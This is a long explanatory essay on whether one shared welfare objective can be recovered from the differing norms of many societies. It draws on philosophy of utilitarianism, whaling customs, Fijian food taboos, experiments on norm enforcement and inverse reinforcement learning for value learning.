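# Learning one welfare objective from the norms of many societies

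## Norms, welfare and what it would mean to recover one from the other

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. A group upholds it by approving of people who comply and imposing penalties, or sanctions, on people who do not. Norms differ greatly between societies. One hypothesis is that much of this difference is superficial. It holds that societies have all been working on the same problem, how to make people's lives go well, and have reached different solutions because they live under different conditions. If this is right, someone who studied the norms of enough societies might be able to infer from them a single function that ranks outcomes by how well they go for everyone affected.

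### Two valleys

Imagine two farming valleys. In the upper valley, hail falls in narrow strips, so a storm may flatten one family's barley and spare the next field, and nobody can predict in spring whose crop will be lost. Everyone there expects a household with a full barn to feed a household with an empty one, and a family that refuses will find few helpers at the next harvest. In the lower valley, a river waters every field alike, and each household harvests about the same amount every year. Nobody there expects neighbours to share their grain or objects when a family keeps its own.

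A visitor who wrote down the rules in both valleys would record a disagreement about whether it is wrong to keep one's food to oneself, but the same rules could come from one morality or from two. Suppose both peoples want no household to go hungry. Sharing achieves this in the upper valley, where hail strikes at random, but is unnecessary in the lower valley, where the river already keeps every household fed. The two peoples would then have the same morality and apply it in different conditions. They would have different moralities if people in the upper valley thought neighbours owed each other food whatever the weather, and would go on sharing if the hail stopped, while people in the lower valley would go on eating alone if the hail began.

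Moral philosophers want to know which explanation is true of real societies, because people often cite disagreement between cultures as evidence that no single morality holds for everyone. If local conditions such as hail and rivers explain the disagreement, it is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Some real societies resemble the upper valley. *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks* describes reciprocal cooperation as risk-pooling, a kind of social insurance in which households give up a little now to soften a later loss. *Environmental heterogeneity and commodity sharing in smallholder agroecosystems* reports that food sharing is one of the main ways the Basarwa of northern Botswana reduce risk. Sharing can also be a duty. A participant from Timor-Leste quoted in *Household food practices and implications for food security and child feeding* explained that when a family's buffalo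 dies, the family must share the meat.

Still, a norm that looks like insurance may insure less than it appears to. *Sharing-based social capital associated with harvest production and wealth* found that reciprocal sharing in a Canadian Arctic settlement occurred mostly among highly productive hunters. It found little support for the idea that sharing makes up for a household's lack of other resources. The study had no data on the quantities exchanged, so it also cautions against overestimating how much these hunters insure one another. Explaining a norm by its benefits therefore requires checking whether it provides them, and to whom.

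### What a norm is, and what welfare is

Williams and Gibbs, in *Norms*, distinguish the shared definition of desirable behaviour from the statistical average of what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives tooth-brushing as an example of a habit rather than a norm, since most people do it every morning whether or not they expect others to. The same entry retells a 1972 report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch. Their hiding was good evidence that they had a sharing norm, though an observer who counted shared meals would have concluded that they had none. To identify a society's norms, a learner therefore needs to know what people expect and condemn, as well as what they do.

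Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. They differ on why a bowl of barley at a neighbour's table benefits a widow in the upper valley. On a hedonist theory, the meal benefits her by bringing pleasure and relieving pain. On a desire theory, it benefits her because she gets something she wanted. On an objective-list theory, some things, perhaps including friendship, are good for a person in themselves, so the company may count along with the food.

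The theories agree about the hungry widow but disagree about less urgent cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) considers someone who wants to count all the blades of grass on the lawns of a road. Any satisfaction the person gets from counting is a benefit, but it is hard to believe that fulfilling the desire is a benefit in itself. The valleys raise a similar problem, because if friendship belongs on the list, eating supper privately may deprive the lower valley's people of something that none of them misses.

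A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes for one person, group or agent. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists use "utility" both for a person's good and for the value of any function that represents the person's preferences, and that the two can differ. Here "utility" means only a ranking.

A welfare objective is a single function that ranks outcomes by the welfare of everyone affected. It need not be a simple sum. The entry on rule consequentialism gives an example in which 10,000 people have one unit of welfare each and 100,000 people have ten, a total of 1,010,000. In a second arrangement, the smaller group has eight units each and the larger group nine, a total of 980,000. A simple sum ranks the first arrangement higher. A prioritarian, who thinks gains matter more the worse off their recipient is, might count the worse-off group's welfare five times,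 which ranks the second arrangement higher, by 1,300,000 to 1,050,000. Both functions are welfare objectives, and feeding a neighbour after hail could rank higher than not doing so under either one.

### Acts, rules and accepted codes

Utilitarianism is the best-known theory built on a welfare objective. According to *Types of Utilitarianism*, its versions share the claims that consequences determine what people ought to do, that only welfare makes an outcome good, that everyone's welfare counts equally, and that welfare can be added up across people.

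Act utilitarians judge each action by its consequences. If a household gives a sack of barley to a neighbour who would let it rot while a family across the valley goes short, the gift is a mistake. Rule utilitarians judge an action by the set of rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted it. If "feed the neighbour whose crop failed" belongs to that set, the household should give, even when giving does slightly less good than some alternative.

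In daily life the two are closer. Hardly any act utilitarian recommends calculating before every action. People seldom know enough to do it, finding out may take more effort than the decision is worth, they make mistakes and favour themselves, and (this last reason is more disputed) nobody could trust neighbours who might break a promise whenever their calculations favoured it. So act utilitarians also advise following rules. *Types of Utilitarianism* recommends the commonsense norms of one's own society as rules of thumb, because they are "based on society's experience of what promotes overall well-being". Mill and Sidgwick each held a version of this view, and it is very nearly the hypothesis about the valleys. It may be a good enough reason to obey norms, but it needs evidence before we can use it to infer welfare from them.

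Rule utilitarianism treats a good moral code as a means to good consequences. The entry on rule consequentialism gives a reason why a learner should not infer from this that each society's code is the best one for its circumstances. Suppose a society has brought people up to believe that women should be subservient to men. Getting them to abandon that belief would impose burdens, and if those burdens counted in the comparison of codes, they would favour the sexist code merely because people already accept it. The entry therefore proposes comparing codes as if teaching them to children who have not yet learned any. One advantage is that the theory then endorses the same code for Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s, although the two started from different attitudes to race. Some philosophers disagree and want the theory to allow for such differences between societies.

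The dispute applies to the valleys. Everyone can agree that hail is a reason for a different rule, just as a warm coat does more good in a freezing climate, but people disagree about whether an entrenched moral belief is also a reason. If it is not, the code a society accepts can differ from the code that would be best for it, even when its circumstances stay the same.

### The hypothesis as a scheme

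A careful version of the hypothesis has to leave room for bad codes. It can be set out like this:

A society's norms depend on a welfare function that all societies share, and on the society's own circumstances, factual beliefs, distribution of power and historical accidents.

Recovery then means inferring the welfare function from the norms while accounting for everything else on the list.

A false belief can lead to the same norm as a circumstance such as hail. If people in the lower valley thought that the river dried up for misers, they might share as strictly as people in the upper valley, with no change in the river or in their concern for each other's welfare. Power also matters, because the people who benefit from a norm may be able to enforce it. For example, the owner of the only mill might teach that every family owes the mill a tenth of its grain. Accident explains the rest, which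 may be a lot. Settlers might, for instance, bring a sharing norm from a stormier place and never drop it. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms compares a system of norms to a grammar, which specifies what is acceptable although nobody designed it.

The additions make the hypothesis more believable but harder to test, because a learner that can attribute any ill-fitting norm to power or accident can reconcile any set of norms with any welfare function. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires evidence about the other factors from outside the norms themselves, such as weather records, what people say they believe about the river, who owns the mill, and when the custom began. The claim that the societies share one welfare function also needs support. A learner that assumes this from the outset will find a single function even if the peoples of the valleys care about different things, and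 will then misdescribe them.

The scheme as written also leaves out the possibility that norms may shape welfare. The sociologist Talcott Parsons, whose theory the same entry summarises, held that people absorb norms in childhood and that these norms then shape what they need and prefer. The entry reports experimental evidence against parts of his theory, but if the theory is even partly true, then on a desire theory of welfare, the upper valley's norms would have helped to shape the welfare that the learner is trying to recover from them.

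### Learning an objective from conduct

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people care about from their conduct or judgments instead of specifying it in advance. LessWrong's *Value Learning* traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey, who suggested in 2011 that an artificial agent should start with a pool of possible utility functions, assign each a probability, and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in.

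The most developed technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations and actions, and the system learns by trial and error how to collect the largest total over time. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner observes someone's actions and infers which rewards would make those actions sensible.

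To answer, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists the standard ones. The simplest is optimality, where people always choose what best serves their preferences. Another is Boltzmann rationality, where people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. When the evidence is a society's norms instead of one person's choices, the scheme above has to serve as the behavioural model, and it is far less exact than either of these.

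Designers of AI systems have a practical reason to want the objective behind the norms. A machine that had learned only the upper valley's rule would carry grain from door to door in the lower valley, where nobody needs it. If it had learned why people share, it could work out that the practice is unnecessary there. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this advantage of the method: a reward function can transfer to another agent, and remains a useful basis when the new setting differs mildly from the old one. A second attraction is convenience, which calls for a little suspicion. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that reinforcement learning and act utilitarianism both look for the action that maximises some quantity, so systems built this way may be easier to align with utilitarian theories than with theories of rights.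 This similarity is a fact about the tools and gives no reason to think that a single such quantity lies behind the norms of actual societies.

### Three standards of success

"Recovering welfare from norms" can mean at least three things, and a learner may achieve one without the next.

In **prediction**, the learner forecasts a society's norms from other facts it knows about that society. Someone who had noticed only that valleys with hail tend to have sharing norms could predict the norms of a third valley from its weather records, with no idea of welfare. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, draws a related distinction between imitating people, which at best matches what they already do, and learning what they care about, which could let a system do better for them than they would have done themselves.

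**Identification.** The learner shows that one function explains the norms and that its rivals do not, apart from rivals that differ only in ways that make no difference, such as a constant added to every number. Good predictions do not establish this. Suppose the richest house in the upper valley has fields so scattered that some always escape the hail, and that it gains loyal dependants by feeding everyone else. One function ranks outcomes by how well all the households eat. Another ranks them by the standing of the richest house. Both predict sharing where hail falls and none where the river runs, because in the lower valley nobody needs feeding. A hundred more valleys of these two kinds would not separate them. A valley where the richest house lost standing by sharing might. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report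 the general form of the trouble for individual agents: typically several reward functions are compatible with the same behaviour. (A learner can also have the right function and still predict badly, if power and accident do most of the work in shaping norms.)

To measure welfare, the learner has to show that the function it has identified tracks how well people's lives go. A function could explain every norm on record and still track something else, such as the size of the harvest. The economist George Akerlof's 1976 analysis of sharecropping, which the entry on social norms offers as a leading example of norms serving social welfare, shows how easily the two can be confused. A fixed wage would put the risk of a failed crop on the landlord, who can bear it better than a poor tenant can, but it would give the tenant no reason to work beyond the minimum. Sharecropping gives the tenant a reason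 to work harder, so production rises. A function fitted to that norm would reflect the larger crop and could easily miss what a bad year does to the tenant.

Even a function that fits people's own preferences may not measure their welfare correctly. Suppose the upper valley loses a little grain in carrying and storing what it shares, so that families eat slightly less on average but never starve, and they prefer this arrangement. They might prefer it because a bowl of barley does far more good to a hungry person than to a full one, or because each bowl does about the same good but risk to one's welfare is itself bad. The same utility function can represent their preferences in both cases, yet a hungry year reduces their welfare much more in the first case than in the second. Broome credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with seeing in 1951 that a utility scale derived from choices under risk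 has no special ethical significance. Broome allows that there is a theoretical argument for treating such a scale as a measure of welfare, but the choices alone do not justify doing so.

The evidence for this last standard therefore has to come partly from outside the norms. A hedonist would want to know how people in both valleys feel, and a desire theorist would want to know what they want and whether they get it. A defender of an objective list would have to argue for the list. Outside evidence is needed because, as Gabriel argues, nobody can work out what people ought to do simply by studying what they do or believe, since their actions or beliefs could be mistaken.

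## Deciding whether norms carry information about welfare

To infer welfare from norms, a learner first needs a behavioural model, which is an account of how norms come about. The upper valley's rule about feeding a neighbour after hail may survive because generations of farmers saw that fewer children starved when households shared, in which case the rule is evidence about welfare. Or it may survive only because anyone who breaks it loses friends, and the valley would enforce an arbitrary rule about hats just as strictly. The rule is then evidence about what happens to rule-breakers and little else. The two cases can look identical to an observer, so everything the learner then infers depends on which account it adopts.

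### Rules as stored experience

Critics objected that utilitarians would have no time to calculate before acting. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill replied that there had been ample time, namely "the whole past duration of the human species". Over that time, he argued, people learned which actions tend to help and which to harm, and the beliefs they handed down are the moral rules that most people now live by. He compared relying on these rules to sailors taking the Nautical Almanac to sea already calculated.

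Mill thought the almanac contained errors. He insisted that the received code has no divine right and that people still have much to learn about the effects of their actions. So a learner that adopts his model should treat each norm as a measurement of welfare with some error. Mill does not say how large the error is or whether it leans in one direction.

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, called commonsense morality "unconsciously Utilitarian" and tried to show this case by case. People expect more courage of a soldier than of a priest, because soldiers meet more sudden danger. They value candour but hardly expect it of a diplomat who has secrets to keep. Sidgwick thought the same pattern holds across societies, and borrowed three examples from the philosopher Dugald Stewart. South Sea Islanders treated theft as a trivial offence because staying alive there took little or no labour. Societies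 with little commerce condemned lending at interest because the lender was usually profiting from somebody's distress. Where the law punished crime poorly, people excused private killing.

None of this requires anyone to have had welfare in mind. Sidgwick observed that the further back in history he looked, the less clearly people connected their rules with happiness. Those earlier people thought gods would punish whoever broke the rules.

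The case is weaker for a learner than it looks. Sidgwick asked only that each rule tend to promote happiness to some degree, not that it do so better than the alternatives, and almost any rule passes that test. Even in the upper valley, a rule against sharing would pass because it might encourage thrift. Stewart's explanations were also post hoc. One of Sidgwick's own examples, the greater stress on chastity in women than in men, now looks more like a result of men's power than of any tendency to promote happiness.

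Sidgwick knew that moral codes matched utility only loosely. Codes vary, he thought, with the actual effects of actions, with how well people foresee those effects, and with how much they care about them. A community that feels nothing for strangers will have rules that ignore strangers, however well it understands the consequences. He added other sources of error, including the wish to please superiors, false religions, and religious teachers whose unusual sensibilities became everyone's duty. Competition between communities might eliminate the most damaging codes, but a community with a bad code could survive through other advantages, and a code could preserve a community without making its members happy. He concluded that utilitarians had to revise the inherited rules thoroughly. If the rules had matched utility perfectly, his theory would have had almost no practical use, because people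 could have gone on obeying the rules. Likewise, if every norm were already the best one for its society, the welfare function recovered by the learner would be useful only in circumstances that no society had yet met.

### Who owns the whale?

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson proposed a narrower claim that is easier to check. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989), he predicts that close-knit groups will develop norms that maximise their members' wealth, at least for everyday problems. A group is close-knit when its members deal with one another continually, and so have the information and power to keep each other in line. A norm maximises wealth when it minimises the sum of two costs: the time and trouble of settling disputes, and the value lost because the rule gives nobody a reason to produce it.

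His evidence comes from whalers between about 1750 and 1870. Court records show single whales worth more than $2,000, at a time when an American family earned perhaps $600 to $800 a year. Often one ship harpooned a whale and another killed it. No government or trade association had set rules for who owned such a whale, and the whalers settled ownership by custom.

Off Greenland, British crews hunted right whales, which are slow and mild. Under their rule, a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line attached it to the boat. The rule was easy to apply, and it rewarded the crew that had done the hardest work, since a right whale seldom broke the line. If a dead whale sank and the crew had to cut it loose, whoever found the carcass days later could keep it.

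Sperm whales swim faster, dive deeper and fight back, so lines often broke or crews had to cut them. They also travel in schools, and a crew that stopped to secure one whale would lose the rest. American whalers who hunted them tended to use a different rule, under which the first crew to harpoon a whale owned it for as long as they kept up the chase. People could argue about whether a chase was still on, but according to Ellickson, the better incentives outweighed the extra arguments. Around the Galápagos, a crew that had slowed a whale by attaching a float to it split the carcass equally with the crew that took it. On Cape Cod, finback whales sank when killed and washed ashore days later, so the whaler who killed one kept it and paid the finder a small reward.

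The hypothesis also rules out some norms. If possession alone had decided who owned a whale, ships would have waited for others to do the dangerous part of the hunt. Ellickson found no fishery with that rule.

He acknowledged the weaknesses in his argument. He had explained the norms after the fact, and a successful prediction would have been more persuasive. He reasoned from the habits of each species, but whalers varied their rules by fishery, perhaps because that was simpler. The records are also incomplete, and some come from a novel, *Moby-Dick*.

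Recovering welfare from norms raises two further problems. The first is that a gain in wealth, like the sharecroppers' larger crop, need not be an equal gain in welfare. Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of Ellickson's later book, describes his thesis as being about norms that maximise members' welfare, but Ellickson's essay on whaling considers wealth. The second is deciding who counts as a member. Whalers used up one fishery after another and sailed to ever more remote seas. Ellickson suggests that this may even have suited the New Englanders, who had reason to take the whales before Japan or the American South entered the trade. He warns that norms which enrich a group may cost outsiders more than the group gains. A welfare objective has to include those outsiders, and perhaps the whales.

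### A taboo that works

The best-tested case concerns ciguatera, a poison that builds up in large reef fish. It can cause months of illness, harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) studied it in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where 58% of a random sample of 60 adults recalled at least one episode of fish poisoning.

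The researchers asked mothers which of 17 foods were taboo during pregnancy and breastfeeding. They had chosen the dangerous items from the scientific literature, independently of the villagers' beliefs. More than 87% of the women reported a pregnancy taboo on rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle, the five toxic kinds on the list. Fewer than 5% reported one on staples such as yams and cassava. The researchers then used interviews with 75 women about 269 pregnancies to estimate how often the women had suffered fish poisoning at different times of life.

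| Period of a woman's life | Poisonings per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 |

The rate was about 30% lower in late pregnancy and about 60% lower during breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich looked at the last 28 weeks of pregnancy separately because nausea puts many women off all fish in the first trimester, which would have made the taboo look more effective than it was.

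This evidence is much stronger than a plausible story about why a rule exists, because the researchers measured whether the rule has the effect the story depends on. But almost every woman kept the taboos, so the researchers could not compare women who kept them with women who did not. They instead compared the same women at different times and relied on memory, and anything else that changed a mother's diet could have contributed to the difference.

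The study also fills a gap in Mill's account, which leaves unclear how experience turns into rules. Henrich and Henrich argue that people learn the taboos mostly from their families, then correct them by copying older women with a reputation for knowledge and success. If women with healthy families attract more imitators, useful taboos will spread even though nobody understands the poison. But this process selects for health and family size, so it would favour a taboo that made mothers miserable as long as their babies survived. It also fails to filter out some useless taboos. Between 13% and 37% of the women avoided foods such as octopus and freshwater eel during pregnancy, which Henrich and Henrich attribute partly to quirks of human thinking.

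Food taboos elsewhere fit the hypothesis less well. In eastern Indonesia, according to *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children*, mothers kept fish from infants because they believed it caused allergies and upset stomachs. In the wet season, 32% of mothers ate fish when their child did not, although fish was among the most nutritious foods available. *Motivations for food prohibitions during pregnancy and their enforcement mechanisms*, a study from rural Ghana, says that pregnancy taboos in general usually don't match medical advice. The evidence from Madagascar is less clear. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link* found that farming peoples more often avoided foods for fear of a big baby and a difficult birth. Fishing peoples gave other reasons, some involving witchcraft, but their taboos may still protect against real dangers.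 A learner that had studied only Fiji would greatly overestimate how well food taboos in general protect welfare.

### Rules with more than one right answer

Some norms serve welfare even though their specific content reveals nothing about it. Everybody gains when all drivers keep to the same side of the road, and left works as well as right. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they pick the same side and 0 if they collide. Both "everyone left" and "everyone right" are then stable, because nobody gains by switching alone. A learner can infer from Britain's rule that people dislike collisions, but not that the British value driving on the left. Economists and lawyers call such arrangements conventions, and *Norms in Law and Economics* treats them separately from norms proper, which people also obey out of guilt and a wish for esteem.

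One convention can be worse than another. If the upper valley holds its market on a day when the road usually floods, a household that turns up on a drier day will find nobody to trade with. So the market can stay on the bad day for centuries, even though everyone would prefer another.

Punishment weakens the link between norms and welfare much further. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. In an invented example, fifty households each burn a sack of barley every midsummer. If one refuses, the other 49 each withhold help worth a tenth of a sack, so the refuser saves one sack and loses 4.9. Anyone who helps a refuser gets the same treatment. No household can do better by stopping on its own, so the burning continues, though it destroys fifty sacks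 a year. Each household would face the same calculation if the norm were to share the sack instead of burning it. How firmly a group upholds a norm is therefore a poor guide to how much good the norm does.

### Norms that fail the people who hold them

Ellickson expected close-knit groups to have good norms. The legal scholar Eric Posner disagrees. In *Law, economics, and inefficient norms* (1996), he argues that under many plausible conditions such groups will have norms that prevent them from getting the full benefit of acting together. He blames unequal information, strategic behaviour and moral tradition. In the upper valley, for example, households might hide grain before the storm season and plead poverty afterwards. They might hold out against a better rule in the hope of a larger share, or refuse to discuss one because their grandparents thought measuring a neighbour's barn was shameful.

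Posner also explains why norms may be slow to improve. A few legislators can meet and decide to change a law, but a norm changes only when many people, more or less unconsciously, begin to approve and disapprove of different things. He grants that this gives everyone a hand in making the norms they live under, which voters do not have in making statutes. Some people may still have more influence over norms than others.

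*Food taboos* describes communities in Papua New Guinea where women may not eat fresh meat, juicy bananas or any red fruit from the forest, because people think of menstruation as a kind of permanent sickness. It also finds that some taboos guard against real or supposed health dangers, and that part of a society clearly tends to reserve certain foods for itself. A single rule can have both motives, and the people who benefit may sincerely believe in the danger. A learner built to treat the rule as good for everyone would infer that women there do better without fresh meat.

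Norms can also mislead when people are wrong about each other's views, even if power and false beliefs about food play no part. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked young married men in Saudi Arabia whether women should be free to work outside the home, and how they thought other men like them would answer. Most were in favour, and most underestimated how many others were. When the researchers corrected this mistake for some of the men, they became more willing to help their wives look for work. Before that, each man's silence had given the others a little more reason to think he disapproved. A record of the norm would have shown a shared objection to women's employment that most of these men did not hold.

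Sanctions can even fall on people who help the group. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with groups in many cities. Each participant could keep some money or put it into a project that benefited the whole group, and could then pay to reduce another participant's earnings. In some cities, people mostly punished those who had contributed little. In others, they also often punished those who had contributed a lot, and punishment increased cooperation much less.

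In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the public goods game so that contributing lost money for both the contributor and the group. Participants who could punish one another contributed more than those who could not, which left the group worse off. In a further experiment, most people judged it socially inappropriate not to contribute, although keeping the money was better for everyone. They may have carried over a habit that works well in ordinary life. This would fit Sidgwick's remark that moral mistakes often come from extending a useful sentiment to cases where it does not belong.

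These were laboratory games between strangers, and a village that lost money every year might eventually notice. Still, people in the games enforced norms that harmed them, even though no ruler profited, so we can't assume that a norm benefits people just because they enforce it.

### Silly rules

Many other norms appear to do nothing. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if one person's compliance directly gives someone else a material benefit, as with a speed limit. It calls a rule silly if compliance has no such effect, as with most dress codes. The name is deliberately provocative, and the paper stresses that people who live by such rules may care about them deeply.

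Their example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire and keep the finished arrows warm. In one season, the ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine foraging trips. The hunters used nine of the arrows and shot most of the game with a shotgun.

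A hunter may reasonably carry spare arrows, so the number alone does not show that a norm exists. The treatment of one man is better evidence. His arrows are far longer than anyone else's, and he decorates them with bright feathers, which the Awá associate with women's work and the world of spirits. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. A machine that watched the Awá to learn arrow-making might keep only the steps that make an arrow fly straight, and so make good arrows that break the Awá's rules.

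Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that groups spend so much effort on silly rules because these rules help people find out whether their neighbours will still enforce the important ones. They built a model to show how.

Each member of a group is either a punisher, who always acts against a rule violation, or a non-punisher, who never does. Nobody knows the proportion of punishers. In each round, a member first decides whether to stay in the group or leave for a safe payoff of zero. Those who stay meet in random pairs, and each punisher signals that they are one, which slightly reduces their payoff. One member of each pair then randomly becomes the victim and the other the bystander. An outsider breaks a rule only if the bystander is a non-punisher.

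If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider complies and loses 1 when the outsider does not. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses anything. In both cases, the members learn whether one more person is a punisher.

Each member updates their beliefs by keeping two running totals, *a* for punishers and *b* for non-punishers, and estimates the chance that the next bystander will punish as *a* / (*a* + *b*). Ignoring the signalling cost, the group is worth staying in if the true chance is above one half. A member who leaves sees no further signals, so they have no reason to change their mind and never come back.

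In the model, silly interactions are added to important ones rather than replacing them. If nine interactions in ten are silly, a member sees about ten bystanders for every one in an important interaction. When signalling is free, these extra observations only help. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions before deciding whether to stay, where *d* is the share that are silly. With *d* at 0.9999, the member watches 100 interactions, of which on average only 0.01 are important, and so learns almost everything about the group at almost no risk.

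In practice, enforcing rules lowers the enforcer's payoff, so the researchers simulated groups of 100, varying the size of this loss and the share of silly rules, with 1,000 groups for each combination. They began with a calm society, where 60% of members were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of it, and found that silly rules only did harm. Each member is the victim half the time, so an important interaction earns 0.1 on average. If nine interactions in ten are silly and each signal takes 0.02 from the punisher's payoff, a punisher loses 0.2 over ten interactions to earn that 0.1. If each signal takes only 0.0005, the loss is a negligible 0.005.

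Next they simulated a false alarm. The proportion of punishers stayed at 60%, and so did the members' best guess, but their confidence in it fell sharply. Their totals for punishers and non-punishers went from 30 and 20, equivalent to fifty past encounters, to 1.2 and 0.8, equivalent to two. One meeting with a non-punisher would now lower a member's estimate to 40%, whereas before it would have lowered it only to about 59%. In groups with few silly rules, many people therefore left after a little bad luck. Where nine interactions in ten involved silly rules and signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, people saw enough bystanders to recover their confidence. About 75% of those groups still existed after a period containing roughly 250 important interactions per member, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and those that survived lost most of their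 members first.

Finally, the researchers tested a justified alarm by cutting the proportion of punishers to 40%, so that members would do better to leave. Groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few such interactions, while the others lingered. A steady flow of information about enforcement therefore reassures people when enforcement is sound and prompts them to leave when it has failed.

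Much depends on the model's assumption that a punisher enforces every rule. If a man who scolds his neighbours for bright feathers would ignore a theft, his scolding gives no information about theft. The simulations cannot show whether real enforcers are this consistent, so answering that question requires fieldwork.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents to gather berries, one kind of which was poisonous but did no harm until 100 steps after it was eaten. An agent that ate a taboo berry appeared to the others in a different colour, and they could earn a reward by punishing it. A taboo on the poisonous berry helped the agents. When a second taboo was added, on a harmless berry, they learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle stages of training.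 The researchers explain this by the extra chances to learn how to punish. Because the program supplied both the taboos and the reward for enforcing them, the experiment shows how useless rules can help once they exist, but not how they arise.

If either account is right, a rule can affect welfare through the system it belongs to rather than through its content. A learner would be wrong to include dark feathers in the Awá's welfare function alongside food and safety. It would also be wrong to discard every such rule as noise, because a group that lost them all might no longer be able to tell whether its members would stand up for one another. But a different set of silly rules would serve the same purpose, so the learner can't infer anything about welfare from the rules' content.

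However, "silly" refers to material benefits, and welfare may include more. If an Awá man's life goes better because he is at peace with his ancestors, a desire theorist or an objective list theorist could count the feathers as contributing directly to his welfare. The learner therefore cannot classify the rule without taking a position on what welfare is.

### Telling the kinds apart

The most useful sign that a norm tracks welfare is that it changes when its benefits change. Whalers altered their rules where the whales fought harder, and Fijian taboos apply to the fish that carry poison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect important rules to vary only when something causes them to, whereas silly rules can vary for any reason or none. The test is more convincing when researchers predict the pattern before looking at the data, and when the societies did not inherit the norm from a common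 ancestor. It also takes time, because a rule may persist after it stops being useful.

Variation can still mislead, because norms that serve the powerful also change with circumstances. For example, a mill owner may demand a larger tithe after a good harvest. Measuring effects, as the Fijian study did, helps only if the learner measures them for the mill's customers as well as its owner. The learner should trust a norm less when the people who enforce it are exempt from it, or when the people it burdens had no say in it. It should also check a norm's effects on people outside the group, since that is where the whalers' norms caused harm.

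One can recognise a convention when a neighbouring society does the opposite and fares just as well. A gap between what people say in private and what they expect others to say is a sign of a misperceived norm, which should weaken once they learn what others really think. A norm sustained only by punishment is harder to detect, because people who grow up with it may come to believe in it. The best evidence would come from a place where enforcement lapsed for an unrelated reason. If people there soon stopped complying and were no worse off, the norm was probably doing little for them. If they suffered as a result, as households might if nobody enforced sharing after hail, the norm had been protecting them from the harm they did one another by not complying.

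The reasons people give for following a norm are weak evidence of whether it carries information about welfare. Köster and colleagues report that cooks in parts of Latin America add ash to maize and usually explain it as tradition, yet the ash releases a vitamin that prevents a fatal disease. By contrast, the Indonesian mothers who kept fish from their infants could give a medical reason.

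## Separating different circumstances from different values

A learner that had set aside every norm with no bearing on welfare would still find societies disagreeing about the rest, with one permitting what another punishes. The learner has to rule out more mundane explanations before inferring that the societies care about different things.

### Four reasons to disagree

People in the two valleys could disagree about sharing grain because sharing has different effects with and without hail. Their factual beliefs could also differ, as they would if people in one valley thought the river dries up when people refuse to share. The act could also mean different things in each valley. If people in the lower valley give grain only to beggars, a farmer there who finds a sack at the door may take it as an insult. Or their values could differ, and people in one valley might care less whether their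 neighbours eat.

People who apply the same objective in different places, or with different information, will still disagree, so only a difference in values counts against a shared objective.

Nobody can observe values directly, so the learner has to reach them by elimination:

1. Find out what the act does in each society, to everyone it affects.
2. Find out what people believe it does, and look for others who share their customs but not the belief.
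3. Ask people what kind of act it is, which other acts resemble it, and when they would condemn it.
4. Treat any disagreement that remains as a difference in values, for the time being.

Santa Clara University's *Ethical Relativism* gives the example of some societies where people commonly killed their parents once the parents reached a certain age. A visitor might conclude that these people cared little about their parents' lives.

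If a group kills old people who can no longer walk, the learner would start with the effects of the killing. If the group often moves camp and has little food, an old man left alive might die slowly on the trail. The learner would then compare this group with one that has otherwise the same customs but is settled and has plenty of food. If the second group lets its old people live, hardship probably explains the killing in the first.

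If it does not, the learner turns to beliefs. According to Santa Clara University, these people thought the dead were better off in the afterlife if they entered it while still active and vigorous. A son who believed this would think he was harming his mother by waiting. The learner could check whether families who lost the belief also gave up the practice. But converts usually acquire new rules along with new beliefs, so it might be hard to tell which changed their conduct.

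To check the meaning, the learner could ask how people regard a son who kills his mother early to get her cattle. If they banish him but honour the son who follows the custom, they object to murder and do not consider the custom murder.

If families with plenty of food and no belief in an afterlife still killed healthy parents, and their neighbours approved, the learner would have some reason to think these people valued old lives less. The actual case includes no such evidence, and Santa Clara University treats it as an example of agreement on a duty to care for parents.

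A learner that uses elimination may stop too early and attribute too many disagreements to different values. If it is determined to find agreement, it can always suppose that a belief it has not checked explains the disagreement. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1930s about which mistake is more common.

### Duncker and the moneylender

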